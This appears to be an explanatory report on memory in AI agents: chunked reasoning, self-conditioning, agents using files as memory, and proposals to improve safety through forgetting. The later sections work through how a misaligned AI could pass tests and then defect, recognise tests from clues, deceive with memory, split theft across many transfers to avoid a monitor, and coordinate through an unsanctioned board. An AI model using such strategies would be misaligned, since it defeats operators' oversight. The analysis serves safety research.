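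The chunked model scored higher on three sets of competition problems than a model trained in the usual way, with all 24,000 tokens in view. It matched or slightly beat that model on science questions and programming tasks. A model trained with only 8,000 tokens of reasoning in total did 5.5% worse than the chunked model, so the extra reasoning was useful even though the chunked model could never see all of it at once.

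The difference grew when the models could write more than they had in training. The usual model stopped improving at about 24,000 tokens, while the chunked model continued to improve up to 128,000. The chunked model solved some problems only after writing as many as 140,000 tokens.

In a further run, the researchers raised the limit to 96,000 tokens and trained for another 150 steps on harder problems. The model then scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using an average of 36,000 tokens per solution. The researchers estimate that training a model to write about 95,000 tokens on average would take 7 months on one H100 processor if the model works in chunks, and 27 months if it keeps everything in view. Each new token normally has to be compared with every earlier token in the window, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the window's length.

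Larger models could work this way without being trained for it. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 161 when it worked in chunks of 16,000 tokens and 159 with all its earlier text in context. On each of two years of AIME problems, it solved one fewer in chunks than with the full context.

The method works less well when the chunks are very small. Aghajohari and colleagues kept the total at 24,000 tokens and made the chunks smaller, carrying over half a chunk each time. Chunks of 4,000 tokens did almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 did worse throughout training. Untrained models with chunks of 2,000 tokens almost never finished within the 24,000-token total.

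Crosswords were also harder, because the solver has to remember every word it has already found. Chunking did about as well as keeping everything in context on 7-by-7 grids, but worse on 14-by-14 grids. The models in this test were not trained in chunked reasoning. With training, they might have learned to keep more of the grid in their notes.

The system puts the original problem back after every reset, so these experiments don't test whether a model can hold on to an early cue. The agent in the T-maze would have the same advantage if it carried the sign with it. The model can still lose its own intermediate results, but in a maths problem it can often work these out again. Aghajohari and colleagues accept that the method could never work for tasks such as finding details scattered through a long document.

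Within those limits, the results show that a calculation can be longer than the model's memory. A model that sees 8,000 tokens at a time can carry out a calculation of 96,000 tokens if each chunk ends with the information the next one needs.

### When more context makes things worse

An ideal agent never does worse by remembering more, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. Lusena and colleagues found that their search algorithms were more likely to find a policy as good as the best one when given more memory than the best policy required. Language models fall short of the ideal agent because they don't always ignore what they should.

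Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

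A longer text might be harder to use whatever it contains, or the model's earlier mistakes might lead to new ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. (They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.)

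Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, including for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

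Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The system also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

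Deleting old turns helped Gemma3 12B, a model without this training. The fewer recent turns stayed in its context, the longer it kept the total correctly. But this task is unusually well suited to forgetting, because the latest total and the list of words contain everything the model needs. In the T-maze, deleting old turns would remove the sign, which the agent needs at the junction.

Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed runs by language-model agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test, since an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

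History can cause a different problem for robots that learn by imitation. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds of every minute and drives for the other 30, while a recorder notes "stop" or "go" ten times a second. The action changes only twice in each minute's 600 records. An imitator that can see its own last action could repeat it and match the recordings 99.7% of the time, but on the road it would never start again after stopping. An imitator that sees only the current camera image has to use the traffic light. But if the image includes the speedometer, the imitator can infer its last action from its speed and repeat it, so removing history helps only if the current input doesn't contain the same clue.

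### Task length is a different quantity

The research organisation METR publishes a widely used measure of AI systems called the 50% time horizon. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that this horizon was doubling about every seven months on software tasks.

Later estimates are higher and show faster growth. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

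A time horizon of 16 hours describes how long a task takes a person, not how long the model remembers anything. A job that takes a person all day might fit easily in one context window, or the model might do it with dozens of context resets and good notes. The passive T-maze, by contrast, requires a memory of 1,500 steps for a task that most people would find trivial.

Nor does the time horizon measure look-ahead depth. Sinha and colleagues show this, in effect, with a simple calculation. Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps that it can complete with probability $s$ is about

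$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The horizon grows tenfold because the model makes fewer errors, while its lookahead and memory are unchanged. On the same assumptions, the number of steps it can complete 80% of the time is about a third of the number it can complete half the time.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes, and their accuracy can change during a run, as it did in the running-total experiment. Better memory or deeper look-ahead may well have contributed to the growth in METR's estimates, but the estimates alone aren't enough to determine how much.

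### Keeping a finding without using it

An agent that fails at a long task may have lost track of something it found earlier. Lovelace and colleagues tested this explanation on two systems that carry out security tests on practice computers. The older system relies on a person to run its commands. The newer one works by itself, and its planner sees only part of a stored record. The researchers gave each system an extra memory of what it had already examined, to use when choosing its next task.

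The additional memory didn't improve the success rate of either system. With it, the older system took almost three times as long to reason in each cycle, because the model had to keep the notes up to date. This system was tested with the memory on only one computer. The newer system succeeded on all three computers with or without the memory. It never had to repeat a task because of a forgotten result, so there was no forgetting for the memory to prevent.

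In three runs where the older system got stuck, its record already contained findings that pointed to a way forward, but it misread them or kept trying variations of an approach that wasn't working. In one of these runs, the agent did show signs of forgetting for much of the run, redoing an analysis as though it had never done it. But it remained stuck because it later found an important clue and misunderstood it.

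The newer system also got stuck on a longer test. In each of three runs, it worked through 56 to 59 tasks, nearly all of them surveys and small checks, and ran out of its allowance before reaching the goal. It kept dividing the same parts of the system into smaller questions, never repeating an objective, and seldom or never tried to act on the answers.

Lovelace and colleagues conclude that planning may limit these agents more than memory does. The evidence is thin because each condition had only one to five runs, and the models may have seen published solutions to the three main tests in training. The longer runs used a different model without the additional memory. Repeating those runs with the memory switched on, as the researchers propose, would be a better test because they may be long enough for the planner to lose access to important findings.

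## Using the environment as memory

An agent that keeps nothing from one step to the next may still recover part of its past from its surroundings. Someone who leaves a book by the front door at night doesn't have to remember it in the morning, because seeing it will remind them. The agent's policy is still memoryless, but its current input contains information the agent left in its surroundings earlier.

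### A marker at the junction

Suppose an agent starts at a junction with two arms, each one step long. A reward is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm, and the agent can't see it from the junction. If the agent tries the empty arm first, the junction looks the same when it returns.

An agent with one bit of memory tries the left arm and then, if necessary, the right. This takes either one step or three, for an average of two. A memoryless agent that always goes left never finds a reward on the right. One that picks an arm at random each time, with equal probability, eventually finds the reward but takes three steps on average, because it sometimes goes back into the arm it has just tried.

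Suppose the memoryless agent can drop a marker as it leaves the junction. It drops the marker and goes left if the junction has no marker, and goes right if there is one. This takes two steps on average, the same as with one bit of memory, because the marker stores that bit in the environment.

A mark helps only if the agent can see it when it has to choose. In the T-maze, a marker dropped beside the sign would be out of sight at the junction. But the agent could pick up a pebble whenever the sign points left, and turn left at the junction if it is holding one. If picking up the pebble carries no penalty, reading the sign becomes worth its penalty again, as it was for the agent with one bit of memory. A myopic agent would still have no reason to read the sign, because the pebble replaces the missing memory but doesn't lengthen the objective horizon.

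### Learning to write

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), gave agents a few bits of storage outside the policy. The agent observes these bits as part of its input and has extra actions to set or clear them. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for this enlarged problem performs as well as the best policy with memory for the original problem.

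The paper's main example is a cart that has to fetch a load from the right-hand end of a track and bring it back to the left-hand end. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so it needs one bit of memory, like the robot that fetched a key. It sets the bit at the left-hand end and goes right while the bit is set. When it reaches the right-hand end and picks up the load, it clears the bit and goes left.

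A designer can add the bits in two ways. If each change to a bit is a separate action, each bit adds about one action, but every change uses a step. If every action also specifies the new contents of the whole memory, writing takes no extra steps, but $L$ bits multiply the number of actions by $2^L$. With two movements and eight bits, the first design has 10 actions and the second has 512.

Peshkin and colleagues chose the first design to keep the number of actions small. That design would fail at the junction with two arms, because an agent that spent a step dropping the marker would see it immediately and go right without having tried left. The cart doesn't have this problem because it changes the bit only at the ends of the track, where it can tell from what it sees which value the bit should have.

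The researchers compared two learning methods. Sarsa(1), a version of the method that Loch and Singh used, waits until the end of a trial and then moves the estimated value of every choice in it towards the total reward that followed. VAPS(1), which they simplified from a method by Baird and Moore, adjusts the policy in the direction that should raise the expected return. When the only reward comes at the end of a trial, its adjustment for action $u$ at observation $x$ is proportional to that reward and to

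$$\frac{1}{c}\Big[N(x,u) - N(x)\,P(u \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $N(x)$ is the number of times the agent saw $x$ during the trial, $N(x,u)$ is the number of times it responded to it with $u$, $P(u \mid x)$ is the probability it gave to that response, and $c$ is a constant that controls how random its choices are. The bracket is the difference between how many times the agent took an action and how many times it was expected to. If the agent sees $x$ once, the bracket is 0.95 when it takes an action that had a probability of 5%, and 0.05 when the action had a probability of 95%.

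Both methods easily learned optimal policies on the three simplest of five test problems. On a track with five locations, most runs of both methods reached the minimum of nine steps per trial and stayed there, though a few got worse after reaching it.

The methods performed differently once the researchers added a second loading place, where taking a load led to a penalty. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa(1) didn't. A learning agent still sometimes takes the wrong load because it has to explore. Sarsa(1) then lowers the value of every choice in the trial, including the good ones, whereas VAPS(1) assigns most of the penalty to the unusual choice.

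### Why agents write false notes

Writable bits worked in small problems that needed only one bit, but didn't scale to harder problems. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *The act of remembering*. In one of their tests, a downward force keeps the agent away from a cookie until the agent presses a button, and the agent can't see whether the force is on. One bit is enough to record whether it is, but two standard learning methods failed to use the bit reliably.

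One problem is that the agent can record "force off" before it has pressed the button. Its input then looks like the input it gets when it can walk straight to the cookie, so a method that passes values from each observation back to the one before it will give the false note a high value.

An accurate memory can also mislead the learner. Suppose the agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1. Every state looks the same, and the agent can save its latest action in memory. At $\gamma = 0.9$, starting correctly with action 1 is worth $0.9^2$, or 0.81. Starting with action 2 is worth nothing, but it leaves a "2" in memory, which under the correct policy means that the reward is one action away. One-step learning therefore values starting with action 2 at 0.9, more than the correct start. Q-learning, a common one-step method, repeatedly switched between the optimal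 policy and one that earned nothing.

Toro Icarte and colleagues got better results from a memory that holds only real observations, with the agent choosing whether to save what it currently sees. Given six slots for observations, agents with memoryless policies solved hallway navigation problems in which LSTM agents did no better than chance. Learning from rewards further ahead also helped. However, the researchers prove that learning can settle on a poor policy even when the memory is large enough for the best one.

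### Marks left by accident

In all of these experiments, the designers supplied the memory and the actions for writing to it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary surroundings can also act as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation came earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page to keep her place. When she sees the folded corner, she can be certain she once saw the page unfolded.

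Their main theorem concerns a history $H$ that contains at least one artifact. It proves that there is a history $H'$, shorter by one observation, for which

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

where $O_{t+1}$ is the next observation and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The shorter history predicts the next observation just as well because the artifact already implies the observation that is missing.

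The result guarantees a modest saving of one observation, or more if the history contains several artifacts that imply different things. Footprints that someone else might have left don't count as artifacts, because they don't guarantee anything about what the agent saw earlier. But an artifact doesn't have to be a mark the agent left. If an agent always enters a corridor at cell 1, seeing cell 4 guarantees that it has already seen cell 3, so cell 4 is an artifact.

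In their experiments, Martin and colleagues count the adjustable weights an agent needs to learn a task, which is different from the memory discussed so far. All their agents choose actions from the current image alone. In their terms, an agent "externalises memory" if it needs fewer weights to perform equally well when artifacts are visible than when they are not.

The agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each with its own faint pattern of dots. The simplest agents computed the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels in view, with between 16 and 576 weights per action. The researchers trained each type 30 times, with and without something extra to see in the grid:

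| What the agent could see | Result for the simplest agents |
|---|---|
| The shortest path to the goal | 16 weights did better than 64 without a path |
| A path made by random moves | 256 weights did better than 400 without a path |
| Landmarks of various shapes | 256 weights did better than 400 without landmarks |
| The agent's own fading trail | A statistically significant saving only at 256 weights |

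Agents with fewer than 256 weights couldn't reach the goal without a path, but reached it reliably when the shortest path was visible. Small neural networks also benefited from some of the fixed paths and from the landmarks.

The fixed paths work more like signposts than memories, since the agent didn't make them. The landmarks don't record anyone's behaviour, so part of the benefit may come from making places easier to tell apart. Among the simplest agents, those with fewer weights also received a smaller image, which makes it harder to tell which of the two the path was compensating for.

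The fading trail is the closest to memory in the ordinary sense. The agent left a noisy path wherever it went, and the path slowly disappeared. Martin and colleagues call the result unintentional memory because the trail improved the agent's later choices, even though the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal and not for leaving or following a trail. The evidence is thin, with one clear result and a weaker one at 400 weights, but total reward rose at almost every size.

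If the effect is real, a myopic agent could use traces that it leaves as a by-product of moving around, even though it has no reason to spend effort on a note that will help it later.

### Files, comments and notes

Language-model agents often work in places that are easy to write on, such as a folder of code. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes their choices with the formula

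$$a_t = \pi\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $M_t$ is the stored memory, $R$ picks out the part of it to read, and $g_t$ is the current goal. After each step, the system updates $M_t$. The model is a memoryless policy over everything in the outer brackets, like the agent with the marker, and the past reaches it only through what $R$ returns.

*Memorix* (2026) distinguishes two ways files return to an agent. The system loads rule files in full before the agent starts, so the agent always sees them. Ordinary files, including patches and intermediate results from earlier sessions, enter the context window only when the agent opens them, so they are useful only if something prompts the agent to look. A comment in a program falls in between, because an agent that opens the file to change the code will usually read the comment too.

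The AI company Anthropic relies on such files for projects that don't fit in one context window. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". A first agent sets up the workspace, and later agents each make some progress and leave files for the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model create, read, change and delete files in a folder, and these files last from one conversation to another.

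Anthropic's *Building a c compiler with a team of parallel claudes* (2026) describes a large project that used the environment as memory. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions at a cost of $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines, about 50 per session, and could build the Linux operating system kernel. Each new session started in a fresh container, an isolated working environment, with its own copy of the shared code. To divide up the work, an agent claimed a task by writing a small text file in a shared folder and deleted the file when it had finished.

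This demonstration was run by the company that makes the model and had no comparison group. But it shows that a project can extend over thousands of sessions even though each session starts afresh. The unfinished compiler was the main record of earlier sessions' work.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) follows a stored record from the moment an agent writes it. The system may compress the record or merge it with others. Weeks later, a search may return the record to the context window because it resembles the current task, and the record can then affect the agent's plan and choice of tools. Other agents may also pick it up.

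An agent can record information inaccurately. In PASB, an experiment that the survey describes, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less, which is good evidence that the notes affected its behaviour.

Deleting a record doesn't always remove its influence either. The survey describes another study in which agents turned past work into reusable procedures and built new procedures from those. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them as well recovered more but not all of it.

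### What remains after internal memory is gone

Removing an agent's internal memory limits what it can carry forward only if the designer also limits what it can write and later read. If an agent has $k$ bits of internal memory and can write $n$ bits in its surroundings, it can distinguish at most $2^{k+n}$ pasts when its other input is the same. Wiping the internal memory sets $k$ to zero but doesn't change $n$, which is 16,000 for a single page of 2,000 characters at the usual 8 bits per character.

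A designer also has to know where the agent can write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that coordinated for several days through an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used it, although they worked in separate, isolated environments. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, lists workflow rules, stored skills, shared files and cached data among the things that can carry influence from one task to another. The survey notes that a stored item may have no effect until something loads it again, so an agent's present behaviour may not reveal what it has left for later.

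A designer could make the workspace read-only, reset it after each session, or let only a small, approved output through. All of these restrict useful work, because much of it consists of lasting changes. Resetting the compiler agents' shared folder after every session would have kept them from carrying anything forward, but it would also have erased their work on the compiler.

The harm from lacking memory depends on the task. Du notes that an agent barely needs memory to translate a single text but can't do without it on a month-long project. A debugging agent without memory might retry a fix that broke the program days earlier. *Memory as Asset* (2026) adds that agents without persistent memory can't build up knowledge across tasks or improve their strategies from experience.

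Du cites MemoryArena, a set of tasks spread over several sessions in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Agents that actively managed a memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents that had only a long context window. These tasks depend on memory by design, so the loss in ordinary work is probably smaller. In the security tests by Lovelace and colleagues, for example, agents that already kept records did not improve when given a further memory.

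After a reset, a designer can easily restore the agent's instructions, including prohibitions such as never touching a live database, by supplying them at the start of every session. The agent's own discoveries are harder to restore because someone has to decide which ones to keep, and each one put back into the workspace again serves as memory.

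## Proposals to make AI systems safer by making them forget

Researchers have proposed limiting what AI systems remember to prevent several kinds of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful predictor that develops no goals of its own. As one precaution, the predictor would start afresh with every question. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) argues that people should control what agents remember, because agents could use memories of their own past to deceive people or evade safety checks. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes erasing an AI's memory of earlier tests to stop it from behaving well only while it is being tested.

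None of these three proposals would make a capable agent act on the current state alone. Bengio and colleagues come closest, but their rule is for a system that answers questions rather than one that acts. DeChant accepts that agents will have memories. Chen and colleagues would erase memory between tasks but put no limit on what the AI remembers during a task.

Forgetting doesn't always make a system weaker. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of the first programs to beat the best human players at no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They used a simplified model of the game that left out unimportant details of the past, which freed computing power to model the present in more detail.

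### A predictor that starts afresh with every question

Bengio and colleagues call their proposed system Scientist AI. One part generates theories that might explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system is meant to help scientists with research and to check the actions of AI agents, blocking any that are too likely to cause harm.

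The system's answer depends only on the current question, so asking exactly the same question twice gives the same answer. It may use recurrence while reading a long question, but it resets its internal activations before the next one. Across questions, it is therefore a memoryless policy whose input is the question.

According to Bengio and colleagues, an agent typically has a persistent internal state that stores its goals and facts about itself and its situation, and it updates this state as new observations arrive. The state gives the agent situational awareness and may lead to hidden goals that conflict with people's. A system that keeps nothing between questions has no such state, so it should be less likely to become an agent.

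The word "typically" is needed because an agent can pursue a distant goal without a persistent state, as the agent in the fifty-step walk did. Its goal was built into a fixed table of actions. A neural network's weights can also encode a goal, and a reset leaves them unchanged.

Bengio and colleagues' other arguments against a goal in the weights concern training. Scientist AI would learn by fitting a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for changing anything in the outside world. Training would also favour short theories, because each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. Adding ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would therefore make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times lower. The researchers say that the threat of a hidden agent needs more study. If these arguments work, they would also work for a predictor that remembered earlier questions, so the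 most important protection would not depend on forgetting.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might also infer the system's situation from details in the question, and they suggest leaving out any reference to the AI. If that isn't possible, the user can ask about an imaginary world in which the answer has no effect. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure, so the user could ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast.

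Making a system start afresh on each question prevents some kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose a predictor with a hidden goal would do best to answer 1,000 questions honestly, to win people's trust, and then give one false answer. If it forgets each question, it can't tell when to give the false answer, unless the questions contain a date or serial number that it can use as a count. The operator can check for this by asking the same question with a different date. Because earlier questions have no effect, the operator can also be sure that the system would answer a question in real use just as it answered the identical question in a test.

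### How repeated questions can make an agent

A stateless predictor can become part of an agent if someone keeps asking it what to do. Bengio and colleagues warn that including its previous answers and any new observations in each question would let the whole system update its knowledge over time.

Suppose a program manages a company's purchasing. Every hour, it sends the predictor a record of all orders and sales so far and queries it for the order most likely to produce the highest profit by the end of the year. It places that order, adds the result to the record and repeats the query. The predictor retains nothing between queries, but the program supplies a memory that goes back to January and an objective horizon that extends to December. The language-model agents described in the previous section use stored files in a similar way.

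Asking a stateless predictor for a whole plan at once could also bring back some of the risks of agents, even without a loop. Bengio and colleagues point out that choosing the plan most likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward. The predictor's safety therefore depends partly on what people ask it and what they do with the answers.

A different difficulty arises when the predictor is used to check an agent's actions, because harm can be spread over many of them. Suppose an agent steals money from a company in 200 small transfers, each of which looks normal. A predictor that sees one transfer at a time can't detect the pattern, for the same reason that the robot in the corridor can't tell identical cells apart. Each question to the predictor has to include the earlier transfers. This is compatible with the design, because the predictor receives a record of the agent's past but still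 has no memory of its own.

### Who controls an agent's memories

Episodic memory is memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. For an AI agent, it means a record of what the agent has seen and done since its release, which it can consult later. Few AI systems had much episodic memory when DeChant published his paper in January 2025. His concerns have become more practical now that companies give agents files that persist between sessions.

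One of these concerns is deception. DeChant notes that an agent can tell a simple lie without memory by following a policy of always answering "I did not do that". A deception with several stages is harder without memory, because the agent has to remember what it has done and what it has told people about it.

As evidence, DeChant cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. The model used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about episodic memory, because the scratchpad held reasoning about the current task, not a record of past events, and writing out its reasoning also lets a model do more computation before it acts. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result may not apply to current models.

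DeChant also argues that a model without episodic memory can have only very limited situational awareness. An agent with such memory might notice that safety audits happen at regular times, or resemble one another, and behave better during them. Without memory, an agent couldn't discover a new pattern after its release, but it could still use one it had learned in training, for example from published descriptions of how auditors work.

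Memories can also cause harm without deception. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot goes into the neighbour's apartment to get sugar, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. DeChant also warns that an agent might remember private information and pass it on, or recall a set of episodes that together override its safety training.

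However, the same memories could help people oversee agents. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, but a good record lets people check afterwards what it did and try to explain why. It could also help a government verify that nobody has used a civilian system for military purposes. If agents build plans from past episodes, people could influence those plans by adding good examples and deleting bad ones.

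DeChant also argues that controlling these memories is more practical than controlling other kinds of information. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, including facts that its designers left out of the training data. Its own history isn't public, so that should be the easiest information to keep from the agent. This assumes that the agent hasn't left notes about its history where it can find them.

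He proposes four principles for designing such memories:

- **People can interpret them.** The memories might consist of text or video, or of compressed records from which the system can produce accurate summaries and answers.
- **Users can add and delete them.** For example, a user might remove a trade secret or a dangerous procedure.
- **Users can detach them from the rest of the system.** A separate database makes this easier, since researchers still have no reliable way to delete information from a model's weights.
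- **The agent can't edit them.** If the agent's reward depends on what it reports from memory, it might earn more by changing the memory than by doing better work.

Not all current products follow these principles. Anthropic's memory tool keeps its files outside the model, as DeChant recommends, but lets the model change and delete them. The last principle has a drawback, since an agent that can't correct its notes may keep acting on old mistakes. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the agent add corrections while keeping the original entries.

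Memory helps oversight mostly by giving people a record they can read, and the agent doesn't need access to that record. A designer can therefore log everything the agent does but let the agent remember very little. The main exception is shaping an agent's plans by choosing its memories, which works only if the agent uses them.

It can be hard to prove that a system has forgotten something, since the system or its owner could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, discuss a possible solution for business negotiations. A seller could show an invention to the buyer's AI, which would delete what it had learned if the buyer decided not to pay. The AI would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An inspector might use the same technology to check that an agent starts each session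 with an empty memory. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted information from these environments indirectly, for example by measuring how long operations take.

### Tests that look like the real task

A misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with its operator's, might behave well in tests and then pursue its own goals after deployment. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues propose making the tests look exactly like the real task and erasing the AI's memory after each one. The operator can erase the memory by starting every test, and the real task, from the same saved copy of the AI. The AI may still know how the testing works and how many tests there are, but it can't tell whether its current task is a test.

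Suppose an AI faces one test and then the real task. In the real task, it gets a payoff of 1 if it complies with the operator's wishes and 3 if it defects. If it defects in the test, the operator doesn't deploy it and it gets 0. An AI that remembers the test complies during it, then defects in the real task and gets 3.

An AI without this memory has to use the same probability of defecting, $d$, both times. It is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver, who couldn't tell two intersections apart. With $N$ tests, its expected payoff is

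$$(1-d)^N\,\big[(1-d)\times 1 + d\times 3\big] = (1-d)^N(1+2d)$$

With one test, the best choice is $d = 1/4$, which gives an expected payoff of 1.125. With two tests, the best choice is $d = 0$, so the AI complies every time and earns 1, even though its goals haven't changed.

The number of tests needed grows with the reward for defecting. If the reward is 1 for complying and $R$ for defecting, the AI always complies once there are at least $R-1$ tests. That means 99 tests if $R$ is 100, and 999,999 if $R$ is a million. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, find that the benefit of perfect recall can be unlimited. This example illustrates why, because with enough tests a forgetful AI gets 1 and one that remembers gets $R$, however large $R$ is.

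In this example, the AI complies because it cares about what happens after the current task. If its objective horizon covered only the current task, it would defect every time, since defecting serves its objective better whenever the task is real, and the first test would reveal that it was misaligned. This kind of forgetting uses the AI's interest in being deployed to influence what it does now, without shortening its objective horizon.

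### An AI that would rather not run than comply

Most of Chen and colleagues' paper is about a worse case, in which the AI would rather not be deployed at all than comply. Suppose complying in the real task gives it a payoff of −1, defecting gives it 3, and not being deployed gives it 0. If the operator deploys it only after it complies in all $N$ tests, its best probability of complying in each task is

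$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times\frac{3}{4}$$

This never reaches 75%, because at that level deployment would be worth nothing to the AI on average. More tests make it more careful in each one, but they also give it more chances to reveal itself:

| Number of tests | Chance of complying in each task | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 68% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 71% | 0.1% |

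With enough tests, the operator almost always catches the misaligned AI. An aligned AI passes every time, because it would comply anyway. But if a misaligned AI passes ten tests, it still has a 32% chance of defecting in the real task.

The operator may sometimes gain from deploying an AI that it knows to be misaligned. If a bad result does as much harm as a good result does good, the AI only needs to comply more than half the time. The operator could promise to deploy any AI that complies in slightly less than 75% of a large number of tests, and a misaligned AI would then comply just often enough to qualify. But if a bad result does 100 times as much harm as a good result does good, the AI has to comply more than 99% of the time, which this AI will never do. When the possible harm is very large, the operator can use the tests only to keep misaligned AIs out.

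### Can uncertainty replace forgetting?

An AI with a perfect memory can also be unsure whether a task is real. Suppose the operator decides at random before each task whether it will be a test, with a 10% chance each time that it is real. Take the milder AI from the first example, which earns 1 for complying in the real task and 3 for defecting. Defecting now is worth 0.3 on average, while complying in every task up to and including the real one is worth 1. The AI therefore always complies, although it remembers every test. It will do so as long as the chance that a task is real is below one in three.

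To catch the AI that would rather not be deployed than comply, the operator could pick the number of tests uniformly at random from 0 to 99. The AI's best policy is then to defect in the first task, so the operator catches it 99% of the time. In the other 1% of cases, the operator has to deploy the AI without testing it.

An operator who suspects that an AI is misaligned will be tempted to test it, and the AI may expect this. Chen and colleagues prove that if the AI remembers everything and the operator can't commit to a plan in advance, testing the AI is no better than deciding without tests. If the AI can't remember earlier tests, the operator can screen out misaligned AIs without committing in advance, because it never has to deploy an AI that it would rather test again.

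### When a test looks like a test

All the calculations for the forgetful AI assume that it can't recognise a test, which Chen and colleagues call a strong assumption. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. The software could identify a test from its current conditions, without remembering earlier tests.

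Chen and colleagues show that enough tests can still expose a misaligned AI that receives imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, provided every clue it might see in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum probability. Suppose a test looks like a test 99% of the time, and the real task looks real 90% of the time. By their formula, the AI with payoffs of −1 and 3 passes 100 tests in a row 37% of the time. It takes about 1,000 tests to reduce this to 2%, compared with ten without clues.

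More tests don't help if the AI sometimes gets a clue that never appears in a test, such as confirmation from a real bank that a payment has gone through. Suppose the payoffs are the same and the AI gets this clue in more than a quarter of real tasks. If there are many tests, its best policy is to comply when it doesn't see the clue and defect when it does. It then passes every test, and forgetting them makes no difference.

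Many valuable tasks may also be unsuitable for this method. Chen and colleagues point out that the operator must simulate the task convincingly and judge whether the AI has done it well, which may be difficult for a project that takes months. The operator must also prevent the AI from leaving itself notes in one test that it can read in the next. Chen and colleagues also say that repeatedly simulating an AI while altering its memory might be unethical if AI systems can be harmed.

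It is also hard to predict what a forgetful AI will do in a more complicated series of tests. Tewolde and colleagues created 61 decision problems with imperfect recall, including some based on testing AI in simulations. A commercial program designed to find the best possible strategy failed on all but tiny problems. Their own methods were much faster but find strategies that are only locally optimal. A better strategy may exist, so an operator can't rely on these methods to determine how much a misaligned AI could gain by deceiving its testers.

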